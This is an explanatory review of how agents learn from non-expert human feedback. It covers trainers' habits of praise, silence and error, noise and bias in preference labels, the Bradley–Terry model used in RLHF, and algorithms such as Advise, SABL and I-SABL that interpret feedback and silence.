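# Learning from non-expert human feedback: using trainers' knowledge and biases, and the risk of misreading what they intend

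## What separates what a trainer intends from what an agent learns?

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person, called the trainer, shapes a computer program's behaviour by reacting to what it does. The trainer may approve or disapprove of an action, pick the better of two results, or stay silent. Trainers often have no technical background. The approach suits tasks that are easy to judge and hard to specify. Most people can tell whether a robot has tidied a room well, but very few could write a formula that scores tidiness.

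A trainer's reactions are imperfect evidence of what the trainer wants. People press the wrong button, praise out of habit, lose concentration and hold mistaken beliefs about the program they are training. If the program treats every reaction as correct, it learns from these errors as well as from what the trainer meant to teach. It can learn faster by allowing for such errors, provided that its model of the trainer is accurate.

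### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked volunteers to train an animated dog. The dog starts at the centre of the screen. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of twelve points, three along each edge, and the dog runs towards one edge. If the dog picks the rat's edge, the rat flees; otherwise, the rat gets into the field. The volunteer can reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

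The dog is the agent, which acts and learns. The position of the rat is the state, and a run towards one edge is an action. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. Here a policy can be written as a table with twelve rows, one for each place where a rat can appear. Each row can hold any of four moves, so there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible tables. The target policy is the one the trainer wants the agent to end up with. Here, the volunteer wants the dog to run to the edge where the rat is.

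Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. As Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) explain in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the agent acts, observes the effects and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible. To do so, it has to repeat actions that have earned reward before (exploitation) and also try actions whose rewards are still unknown (exploration). Usually a programmer writes the reward function in advance, for instance 1 for winning a game and 0 for anything else.

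Rewards can also arrive late. In the rat task the dog's move has no influence on where the next rat appears, so each move stands alone. Most tasks are not like that. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) includes a dog that walks along a row of four tiles, where each step determines which tile it stands on next. An agent in such a task has to weigh a reward now against a reward several steps away, and it does this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent maximises

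r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose a reward of 1 lies three steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.73 today, with γ = 0.5 it is worth 0.125, and with γ = 0 it is worth nothing, because the agent considers only the next reward.

The volunteer's dog has no programmed reward function. It learns only from the volunteer's evaluative feedback, a signal such as "good", "bad" or a score given in response to what the agent did. The simplest way to use this feedback is to count a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the totals. Loftin and colleagues object that a button press is more like a message than a quantity. If one move earns "good" and another earns "Great!", the second move ranks higher under the numerical reading. On their reading, both moves are probably correct, and the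 extra enthusiasm might mean that the trainer was surer of the second one or might reflect the trainer's mood. An agent would therefore learn different policies from the same button presses under the two readings.

### From intent to learned policy

Several steps lie between the volunteer's wish and the dog's eventual habits:

target policy → the trainer's judgement of an action → the signal → the agent's interpretation → the learned policy

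Loftin and colleagues model the trainer's part of this chain. In their model, the trainer compares the dog's action with the target policy, gets the comparison wrong with some probability, and then either presses a button or does nothing. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the machine's part. An interface records the person's reaction, the system translates the record into a form that can update an estimate of the reward, and the agent optimises its policy against that estimate.

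Each of these steps can fail. The target policy can have gaps. For example, a parent who asks the babysitter to have the children in bed by eight has not thought about whether they can stay up on the night of the fireworks. Metz and colleagues note that when the standard is a matter of taste and the person's tastes are inconsistent, a true reward function might not exist, so there may be no settled target to find.

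A trainer can know what they want and give sincere feedback, yet misjudge what the agent did. For example, an owner who comes home to a torn cushion might scold the dog when the cat tore it.

People can judge something soundly and still give feedback that contradicts their judgement. A dinner guest who finds the soup too salty may tell the host that it is delicious, and a volunteer may press the wrong button by accident.

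When an owner praises a dog for sitting but speaks just after it has stood up again, the dog connects the praise with standing. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi treat this as a case of the credit-assignment problem, which is working out which past action deserves the credit or blame for a result. People always respond to an action after some delay, and their response may concern a single moment or everything the agent has done for the last minute. An agent can also misread silence. If a trainer rewards correct moves and ignores wrong ones, an agent built for trainers who punish mistakes and ignore correct moves will count each silence after a mistake as approval.

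Finally, an agent can interpret every signal correctly and still learn the wrong policy because the lessons covered too few situations. Many dogs sit on command in the kitchen but ignore the same command in the park. In the rat task, a volunteer who stops before any rat has come from the lower left corner leaves that row of the table to chance.

These failures can be hard for the agent to tell apart because it receives only the signal. A punishment after a run to the left might mean that left was wrong, that the trainer misjudged the run, or that the trainer hit the wrong button. To infer the target policy from signals, the agent needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a trainer's goal produces feedback. This model may be as crude as "a reward means the action was right", and an agent has one even if its designer never thought about it. Misspecification is any difference between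 the human model and the trainer's actual behaviour, and it can be subtle. For example, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) studies feedback that depends on the agent's current behaviour as well as on the target policy. An agent whose human model leaves out its current behaviour would misread such feedback.

### Noise and bias

Some departures from a trainer's intent matter much less than others because they are random and average out as data accumulate. These random errors are called noise. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and more data doesn't remove it. Averaging twenty readings from a bathroom scale with a jittery needle gives a good estimate of a person's weight, but if the scale always reads two kilos too high, the average will be precise and still two kilos too high.

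The same holds for preference comparisons, which are judgements that one of two behaviours or answers is better. Take a pair in which answer A really is better than answer B. One labeller has no leaning either way but slips at random 25% of the time. Another is drawn to something attractive but irrelevant in B and picks the worse answer 75% of the time. Suppose that every label is independent of the others and that the majority decides. The chance that the majority picks the better answer is then:

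| Number of labels | Labeller who errs at random 25% of the time | Labeller who picks the worse answer 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% |
| 11 | 97% | 3% |
| 101 | over 99.999% | under 0.001% |

More data solves the problem with the first labeller but worsens it with the second, because a small sample of the second's labels can still be mostly correct by chance, and a large sample is less likely to be.

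This calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. If a hundred labellers misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, their errors act as a bias, even though each person made an honest mistake. A bias can also do damage when most judgments are correct. Trainers who add half a point to every long answer may still rank most pairs correctly, but the average score of long answers will be half a point too high however many ratings are collected.

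Whole populations can share a bias, and asking more people does not correct it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem, an example from psychology. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken, very bright and concerned with social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

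### The standard model of a person's choice

Most systems that learn from comparisons use the same human model. It gives each option a hidden reward r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. If option A's reward is higher by 1, the person prefers A with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1, and 0.99 at β = 5. The probability approaches 1 as β grows. It also depends on the size of the difference in reward. At β = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives a probability of only 0.52, so in this model people are inconsistent when options are nearly tied and reliable when one is clearly better.

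For two options, the formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. It is a special case of Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to e^(β × reward). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that this model applies to many kinds of feedback. It treats a demonstration as a choice among everything the person could have demonstrated. It also treats pressing "reward" as preferring what the agent did to what the trainer expected it to do, and pressing "punish" as the reverse. Jeon and colleagues note that psychologists and economists use the same model to describe human choices.

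An agent uses the formula to infer rewards from choices. It starts with some belief about the rewards and, when it sees a choice, shifts its belief towards the rewards that made this choice likely. Suppose the agent considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1, and finds them equally probable at first. A is actually better, but the trainer picks B by mistake. An agent that assumes β = 1 now believes with probability 0.73 that B is better, and a few correct choices will correct this. An agent that assumes β = 5 believes it with probability 0.99. An agent that assumes β = 0 learns nothing from any choice. β therefore sets how much a single human choice counts. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to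 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb.

The best-known use of this model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training the language models behind chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model is fitted to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula so that it predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, a penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from a reference version.

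The logistic model can represent noise but not bias. If β is not negative, the model gives the better option at least an even chance of being chosen, so it can't describe a person who picks the worse answer 75% of the time. Fitting the model to that person's choices distorts the rewards instead. If A is better but the person chooses B 75% of the time, the best fit with β = 1 gives B a reward 1.10 higher than A's (the natural logarithm of 3). More labels make the agent more certain that B is better, because the standard error of the estimated difference falls from about 0.23 with 100 labels to about 0.02 with 10,000.

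Horter and colleagues also point out that the usual practice of fixing one β for everybody treats every departure from the reward as uniform random error. The assumption extends to feedback other than comparisons. According to *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), methods that learn from human feedback commonly assume that people are perfectly rational or at least unbiased, and they perform much worse when this is false.

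A model that contains only noise can still help somewhat with a biased trainer. Ghosal and colleagues first asked people for feedback on practice tasks with known rewards and used it to estimate β. Agents that used this estimate learned the reward of new tasks better than agents that used a default value, including when the feedback was systematically biased. An erratic or biased trainer gets a low β, which keeps the agent from reading too much into any one choice. But if most of the choices favour the worse answer, a lower β only makes the agent reach the wrong conclusion more slowly.

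## How do people without technical training give feedback?

Researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind human models by watching people train simple agents in games and chat rooms. Several habits appear in more than one study. It is less certain how common each habit is among ordinary users, because many participants knew more about computers than most people do and the tasks were small.

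### Rewards for what should happen next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. The robot has to mix the ingredients in the bowl, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, send Sophie back to the start.

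Participants dragged the mouse up to send Sophie a green, positive message or down to send a red, negative one, with a value between −1 and 1. If they clicked on an object while doing this, the message was about that object. They could not tell Sophie what to do, and the instructions described all these messages as feedback. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. All but one managed to teach the task.

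Sophie used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. The algorithm treats each feedback message as a response to what Sophie has just done. But for eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had used last.

Some of those messages could have been late or careless, so Thomaz and colleagues looked for a situation in which only guidance would make sense. They chose moments when Sophie was facing the shelf and the bowl or tray was on it, still empty. No step of the recipe calls for leaving an empty bowl on the shelf, so a positive message about the bowl makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants sent positive messages about the bowl or tray at these moments. In interviews, many said they had used object messages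 to point to what Sophie should use next, while others said they never understood what these messages meant to the robot.

This is good evidence that the habit exists, but it gives only a rough idea of how common it is. Even if the 18 people had been a random sample, 15 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of about 61% to 94%. They were also not a typical group, since they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average. The interface may have encouraged pointing because it let people click on objects that Sophie had not touched.

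An agent that mistakes guidance for feedback credits the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf by mistake, and a participant praises the empty bowl beside it to suggest picking it up next. Q-learning raises its value estimate for putting the flour back, but not for picking up the bowl. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the simulated robot to use guidance and found significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study.

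### More praise than punishment

People seem to lean towards praise when they give feedback. On average, 69.8% of the rewards in Sophie's kitchen were positive. Some of this praise may reflect Sophie's improvement, but most participants already gave more positive than negative messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil that needs encouragement, and several participants said they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or people may give up on punishment because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it, so a participant could easily conclude that Sophie was ignoring the message. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. To test the second, Thomaz and colleagues planned a robot that would undo its last action after a punishment,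 for example by putting down an object it had just picked up.

People also lean towards praise outside the kitchen task. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students train an agent to play Tetris, a game in which falling pieces must form complete rows. Participants could press a key to give positive or negative feedback and press it again to strengthen that feedback, up to a value of 4 in either direction. In every condition of two experiments, they gave more positive than negative feedback per move.

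### Who rewards, who punishes and who stays silent

The volunteers who trained the animated dog differed in when they pressed a button and when they stayed silent. Loftin and colleagues call such a pattern of giving or withholding explicit feedback a strategy. For each training session, they counted how often the volunteer pressed a button after correct actions and after wrong ones. A session is balanced if the volunteer responded more than half the time in both cases, and inactive if the volunteer responded less than half the time in both. It is reward-focused if the volunteer responded more than half the time only after correct actions, and punishment-focused if the volunteer did so only after wrong ones.

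They ran the task with volunteers and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The right-hand column shows the combined sessions from their first three Mechanical Turk studies, in which the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| Strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
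|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewards | Usually punishes | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Usually rewards | Usually silent | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually punishes | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Almost nobody relied on punishment alone. The two groups differed greatly in how many people relied on reward alone, probably largely because of how they were recruited. The 105 volunteers came from a game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online communities for dog owners, one devoted to training by positive reinforcement. Many dog trainers use treats and praise and avoid punishment, so a dog trainer's silence after a mistake is deliberate.

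The volunteer sessions came from two studies, and their separate results support this explanation. In the first half of each session, volunteers in the first study used a balanced strategy 71 times and a reward-focused one 64 times. In the second study, where all but four participants had experience training dogs, the counts were 19 and 62. Within the first study, people with more dog-training experience were also more likely to be reward-focused, and this relationship was statistically significant.

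Pay is another difference between the groups. Mechanical Turk workers received $0.25, plus another $0.25 if their agent reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to supply as much information as possible. The size of the bonus seems to matter little. When Loftin and colleagues tripled it, the share of balanced sessions with the dog rose from 85% to 88%. They had no unpaid Mechanical Turk group, so they can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of who signed up.

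The four categories are also coarse. Someone who rewards every correct move and punishes 51% of wrong ones counts as balanced, while someone who punishes 49% counts as reward-focused. Both are more likely to be silent after a mistake than after a correct move, so an agent could treat their silence as evidence of a mistake. Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms, SABL and I-SABL, to use such differences in when trainers stay silent.

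The researchers had also expected people to be more reluctant to punish a dog than a machine or a less likeable animal. Reward-focused sessions made up 14% of the total for the dog, 10% for the robot, 9% for the snake and 12% for the arrow. The differences between the dog and the robot and between the snake and the arrow were not statistically significant.

In another test, the dog cried out when a worker punished it. The share of reward-focused sessions was then 24%, compared with 14% for the silent dog at the lower bonus and 10% at the higher one. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such cues influenced people's strategies, but their significance tests don't support this (p = 0.25 and p = 0.35). The groups given the crying dog contributed only 25 and 46 sessions, and nobody could check whether the workers' speakers were on. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*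 (2025), however, reports a possible trend towards more positive feedback for a cuter robot.

### How often people press the wrong button

Because the correct move in the rat task is known, Loftin and colleagues could count how often people rewarded a wrong move or punished a correct one. They estimated an average error rate of 8.5% for the volunteers and 3.4% for the Mechanical Turk workers who trained a dog or a robot.

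The volunteers' comments suggest simple mistakes. One kept mixing up the buttons at first. Another complained of bad timing, which is plausible because a new rat appears in the game every two seconds. The model that Loftin and colleagues fitted has no separate term for timing, so a late reward can count as an error about the next move.

These estimates leave out several kinds of error. They come only from explicit feedback, because nobody can tell whether a silence was a mistake. When Loftin and colleagues analysed the strategies of Mechanical Turk trainers, they also dropped sessions in which the agent never reached 50% accuracy. If they did the same when estimating errors, they will have removed some of the most error-prone trainers. Most importantly, the task was easy to judge, since anyone can see which edge a rat is coming from. In a task where the right answer is harder to recognise,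 trainers would make errors of judgement as well as slips.

### How feedback changes during training

Participants in Thomaz and colleagues' study sent Sophie an average of 0.77 messages per action, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of training. By the third quarter, many were sending about one message per action or more. The researchers had expected people to send fewer messages as they got used to teaching Sophie. Some of the analyses cover only the 13 people who finished the whole task, as a software error interrupted four of the others.

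The interviews suggest why. Participants said they came to realise that their feedback helped even when the robot didn't react at once, and they then gave more. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is a fair description of a Q-learning agent, which explores fairly randomly and often shows what it has learned only after it fails and starts again. Participants also noticed, correctly, that messages about objects had no special effect, since the algorithm treated them like any others, and many stopped sending them. However, people gave the most feedback late in training, while Q-learning benefits more from early rewards.

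Feedback can fall over several months when there is no task to complete. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an agent that lived in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met to chat. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it with special commands, and it also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions.

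Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, usually a sign that a reinforcement learning agent is getting worse, even though it had learned what some of its dedicated trainers liked. Its most active trainer, User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls, a word game in which one person announces a sentiment and others chime in if they share it. The policy Cobot learned for User M chose a roll call with probability 0.99. User M nevertheless gave feedback less and less often, and so did User S, another of these trainers.

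Isbell and colleagues conclude that people saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot, or to punish an occasional mistake, once it behaved as they wished. They add that people's tastes change and that LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so some of the decline in feedback may reflect boredom. The best evidence for satisfaction comes from Users M and S, who had strong preferences that Cobot had matched, but they are only two people. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for the vast majority the learned policy stayed close to random choice. Isbell and colleagues also describe LambdaMOO's users as technically savvy.

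The rise in feedback in Sophie's Kitchen and the fall in LambdaMOO may be compatible. Sophie's trainers were paid by results and stopped when they felt the job was done, so any drop in feedback after success would have come after the session ended. Cobot's users in LambdaMOO had no such end point.

Trainers can also change which actions they respond to. Loftin and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each session. In their first volunteer study, trainers kept the same strategy in 84.7% of sessions and switched from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one in 6.9%. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was mostly right, its remaining mistakes stood out enough for trainers to punish them.

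### Whether an agent's mistakes draw out more feedback

If people give less feedback when an agent does well, an agent might get more by doing badly. Knox and colleagues tested this with their Tetris agent, which learned to predict the feedback its trainer would give each possible placement of a piece and normally chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback.

The researchers first tested whether people teach differently when they know they are teaching. They told 27 participants that the agent would learn from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback equally often, and their agents played equally well. On both measures, the evidence favoured no difference over some difference by more than four to one.

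In the second experiment, 19 people trained the normal agent. Another 30 trained an agent that chose worse placements whenever their feedback became less frequent. A third group of 30 trained an agent that played badly on a schedule taken from someone else's session. The third group helps show whether trainers give extra feedback in response to bad play in general or to bad play that follows a drop in their own feedback.

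Across all participants, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, and both misbehaving agents ended up playing worse than the normal one. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten rows per game, because an agent that has learned nothing makes bad moves anyway, so deliberate ones would not stand out. Among these trainers, those whose agent reacted to their silence gave more feedback than those with the normal agent, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). These two groups had 10 and 16 people, and the researchers picked the ten-row cut-off after seeing how the agents' scores were distributed. Loftin and colleagues cite the experiment for the claim that a learner's mistakes can increase feedback, which is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak.

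More feedback didn't produce agents that played better. Knox and colleagues suggest that the additional feedback was mostly about poor placements. Such feedback would help an agent tell a mediocre move from a terrible one, but the agent needs to tell the best move from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback.

### Judging an agent against the last one

People's standards can shift as well. In psychology, a contrast effect occurs when what someone has just seen pushes their next judgement in the opposite direction, so that an average gymnast looks worse after an excellent one. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in feedback to agents. They recruited 900 Mechanical Turk workers for six experiments, 150 in each. The workers watched recordings of agents playing the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider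 and Breakout. Each recording showed one complete game, which they rated from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent").

Ramesh and colleagues had workers rate a recording of a moderately skilled agent. Some workers first watched a beginner, some first watched an expert, and a control group watched nothing beforehand. In all three games, those who had seen the beginner rated the moderate agent higher than the control group did, and those who had seen the expert rated it lower. Practice with the rating scale can't explain this, because it would have moved both groups' ratings in the same direction.

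Each comparison used only some of the 900 workers. About 100 to 115 remained per game after the researchers removed those who failed a comprehension check. When workers could see the score in Pong, the drop after watching an expert was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.07), though the boost after watching a beginner remained. With a more skilled Pong agent, taken from 80% of the way through its training, the researchers found no significant effect. They suspect that workers could hardly tell this agent from the expert.

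The workers weren't training anything, and each saw only two games. A trainer who watches one agent improve would keep comparing its play with how it played earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's numeric feedback depends on the agent's current policy, and contrast effects could be one reason. Contrast effects might also explain part of the inconsistency in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), where eight participants often gave different ratings to performances with similar scores. The participants also used different numbers of rating categories, so some of the variation comes from how people use a scale.

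To estimate the damage to learning, Ramesh and colleagues replaced the human trainer with a simulated one that becomes stricter as the agent improves:

simulated reward = L × the game's own reward

L starts at 1 and shrinks, either linearly or exponentially, as the agent's best score so far rises. The simulated trainer updates it at every new high score, every two million steps, or once, halfway through training. The table gives the agents' average game scores, without the reduction, over the last million of ten million training steps. It leaves out the two-million-step schedule.

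| Game | No reduction | Linear, updated halfway | Exponential, updated halfway | Linear, every high score | Exponential, every high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

Ramesh and colleagues report score losses of up to 98%, which matches the result for Breakout with exponential reduction, where the score fell from 24.2 to 0.4 or less. The other results are much more mixed. With a linear reduction halfway through training, the agent scored higher than with the full reward in all four games, and roughly twice as high in Beam Rider. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number would not change which policy is best, so the harm probably comes from rewards shrinking during training, in some cases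 until almost nothing is left to learn from.

Ramesh and colleagues chose the two curves to represent different ways a trainer might become stricter, and did not fit them to the workers' ratings. The 98% figure therefore shows how badly this learning algorithm can cope with a shrinking reward, but does not estimate how much an agent would lose with a real trainer.

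## How can an agent learn from silence and from a trainer who makes mistakes?

One family of algorithms allows for a trainer's habits and mistakes by treating feedback as evidence about the target policy. These algorithms compute how likely the trainer's reaction would have been if a particular action were the right one, and update their estimate of the policy accordingly, instead of adding up rewards and punishments. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of research on learning from human evaluations is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

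### Weighing approvals against disapprovals

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm named Advise. After each action, the trainer may label it "right" or "wrong". Advise assumes that every label is correct with the same probability C, the consistency of the feedback. Suppose an action has received n "right" labels and m "wrong" ones. If the action is good, the probability of those labels is proportional to Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ. If it is bad, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ. An agent that considers both equally likely at first therefore concludes that

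P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = n − m.

With C = 0.7 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. With C = 0.5, the result is always 0.5 because the trainer's feedback is no better than a coin flip.

The agent also learns from the reward in its environment, such as points in a game. Griffith and colleagues used a version of Q-learning that tracks its own uncertainty, so it can estimate the probability that each action is the best one. Advise multiplies this estimate by the one from feedback and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its experience of the game gives left a probability of 0.3 and right 0.7. The trainer has given left two net approvals, so the estimate from feedback is 0.84 for left and 0.16 for right. The products are 0.25 for left and 0.11 for right, which rescale to 0.70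 and 0.30. The agent now favours left, but a longer record of success with right would have outweighed the same two approvals.

If there are more than two actions, Advise assumes the trainer has exactly one of them in mind, so approval of one action lowers the probability of the others. With four actions and no other information, two net approvals at C = 0.7 raise an action's probability from 0.25 to 0.64.

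Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer. They compared it with three methods that first convert each label into a number, and measured each method's gain over an agent without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods gained 0.58 and 0.16. When the trainer labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still led in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09), but two of the other methods did better in Pac-Man (0.25 and 0.17 against 0.13). Across all the conditions, Advise was the only method that never did noticeably worse than the agent without feedback.

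The other methods need someone to decide how many points a "right" is worth and how quickly its influence should fade, and good settings for a small game may not suit a large one. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to 33,360 states, those methods had almost no effect with their old settings, while Advise still helped. Advise needs only an estimate of C, but a poor estimate can slow learning. With a true C of 0.8, an agent that assumed 0.55 learned hardly faster than one without feedback, because it took two net approvals to mean a 0.60 probability that the action was right, when the correct figure was 0.94. Assuming that the trainer was always right sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can produce a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

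The simulated trainer suited the algorithm well. Its errors were purely random, and it always commented on the latest action. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers changed the game's rewards slightly so that only one was best. Advise also learns nothing from silence.

### What silence says about an action

Loftin and colleagues built their algorithms around a model of when trainers reward, punish or stay silent. The trainer judges whether the action matches the target policy and is wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was right stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise rewards it. A trainer who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it. The two silence rates describe the trainer's strategy. A balanced trainer has a low μ+ and a low μ−, while a reward-focused trainer has a low μ+ and a high μ−.

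The table gives the probability of each reaction for a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9.

| Reaction | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) = 0.81 | ε(1 − μ+) = 0.09 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) = 0.01 | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) = 0.09 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− = 0.18 | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− = 0.82 |

The strategy-aware Bayesian learning algorithm, SABL, uses these probabilities to update its beliefs. For each state, it keeps a probability that each action is correct. After every reaction, it multiplies each of these by the matching entry in the table and rescales the results. Next time, it picks the action with the highest probability. If the trainer presses several buttons after one action, SABL counts only the last, so the trainer can correct a slip immediately.

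Suppose a rat appears at the top of the screen for the first time. The dog considers all four edges equally likely to be correct, runs to the left, and the trainer does nothing. The probability that left was right becomes

0.25 × 0.18 / (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82) = 0.045 / 0.66 ≈ 0.07.

The other three edges rise to 0.31 each, so the dog will try one of them next. But an agent that assumes a punishment-focused trainer (μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1) would swap 0.18 and 0.82 in this calculation and raise the probability of left to 0.60. The assumed strategy affects only the reading of silence:

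| Assumed strategy | Belief in the action after a reward | After a punishment | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Balanced (μ+ = μ−) | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

For the reward-focused trainer, silence is therefore almost as strong a signal as punishment. An agent that assumes a balanced strategy learns nothing from silence, and SABL then treats explicit feedback exactly as Advise does with C = 1 − ε.

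Assuming the opposite strategy can keep the agent repeating a wrong move. Once its belief in left reaches 0.60, the dog runs left again. The trainer probably stays silent again, which raises the belief to 0.87, and a third silence raises it to 0.97. Punishment rarely interrupts this, because a trainer with the habits in the first table punishes a wrong move only 9% of the time. The same trainer mistakenly rewards a wrong move 9% of the time, so the explicit signals cancel out on average and the misread silences determine what the dog learns.

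### Inferring the strategy during training

An agent seldom knows in advance which strategy its trainer will use. I-SABL (inferring-SABL) infers the strategy from the training history. Explicit feedback soon identifies the correct action in some states, and the agent can then count how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those states. If a trainer rewarded 18 of 20 right actions but punished only three of 20 wrong ones, silence in a less familiar state probably means the action was wrong.

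I-SABL repeats two steps after every action. It first takes its current best guess at the policy and weighs all possible pairs of μ+ and μ− by how well they would explain the whole history. Then, in each state, it chooses the action with the highest score:

score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

Here α is positive, and the sign of β depends on what silence means under the inferred strategy. The new policy changes the estimate of the strategy, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. This is expectation–maximisation, a standard technique for estimating something when the data also depend on a hidden quantity.

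For a trainer known to have the habits in the first table, α would be 2.20 (the logarithm of 0.9/0.1) and β would be −1.52 (the logarithm of 0.18/0.82). An action with one reward and two silences would score −0.84, which is lower than the score of zero for an action the dog has never tried. With a balanced trainer, the same record would score 2.20.

### Results with volunteers

Loftin and colleagues first compared SABL with two algorithms that treat feedback as numeric reward. Both count a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and choose the action with the highest average. One ignores silence, much like TAMER, a well-known algorithm for maximising human approval. The other counts silence as zero, as Cobot did. The agent learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% with the numeric algorithms.

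SABL's advantage in this study came from how it handled explicit feedback. It assumed a balanced strategy and therefore ignored silence, so the result doesn't show the value of silence. The comparison also doesn't show which difference in handling feedback mattered, because the numeric algorithms added up repeated button presses while SABL kept only the last one. If a volunteer pressed "punish" three times in frustration, the numeric algorithms would have counted all three presses and SABL only one.

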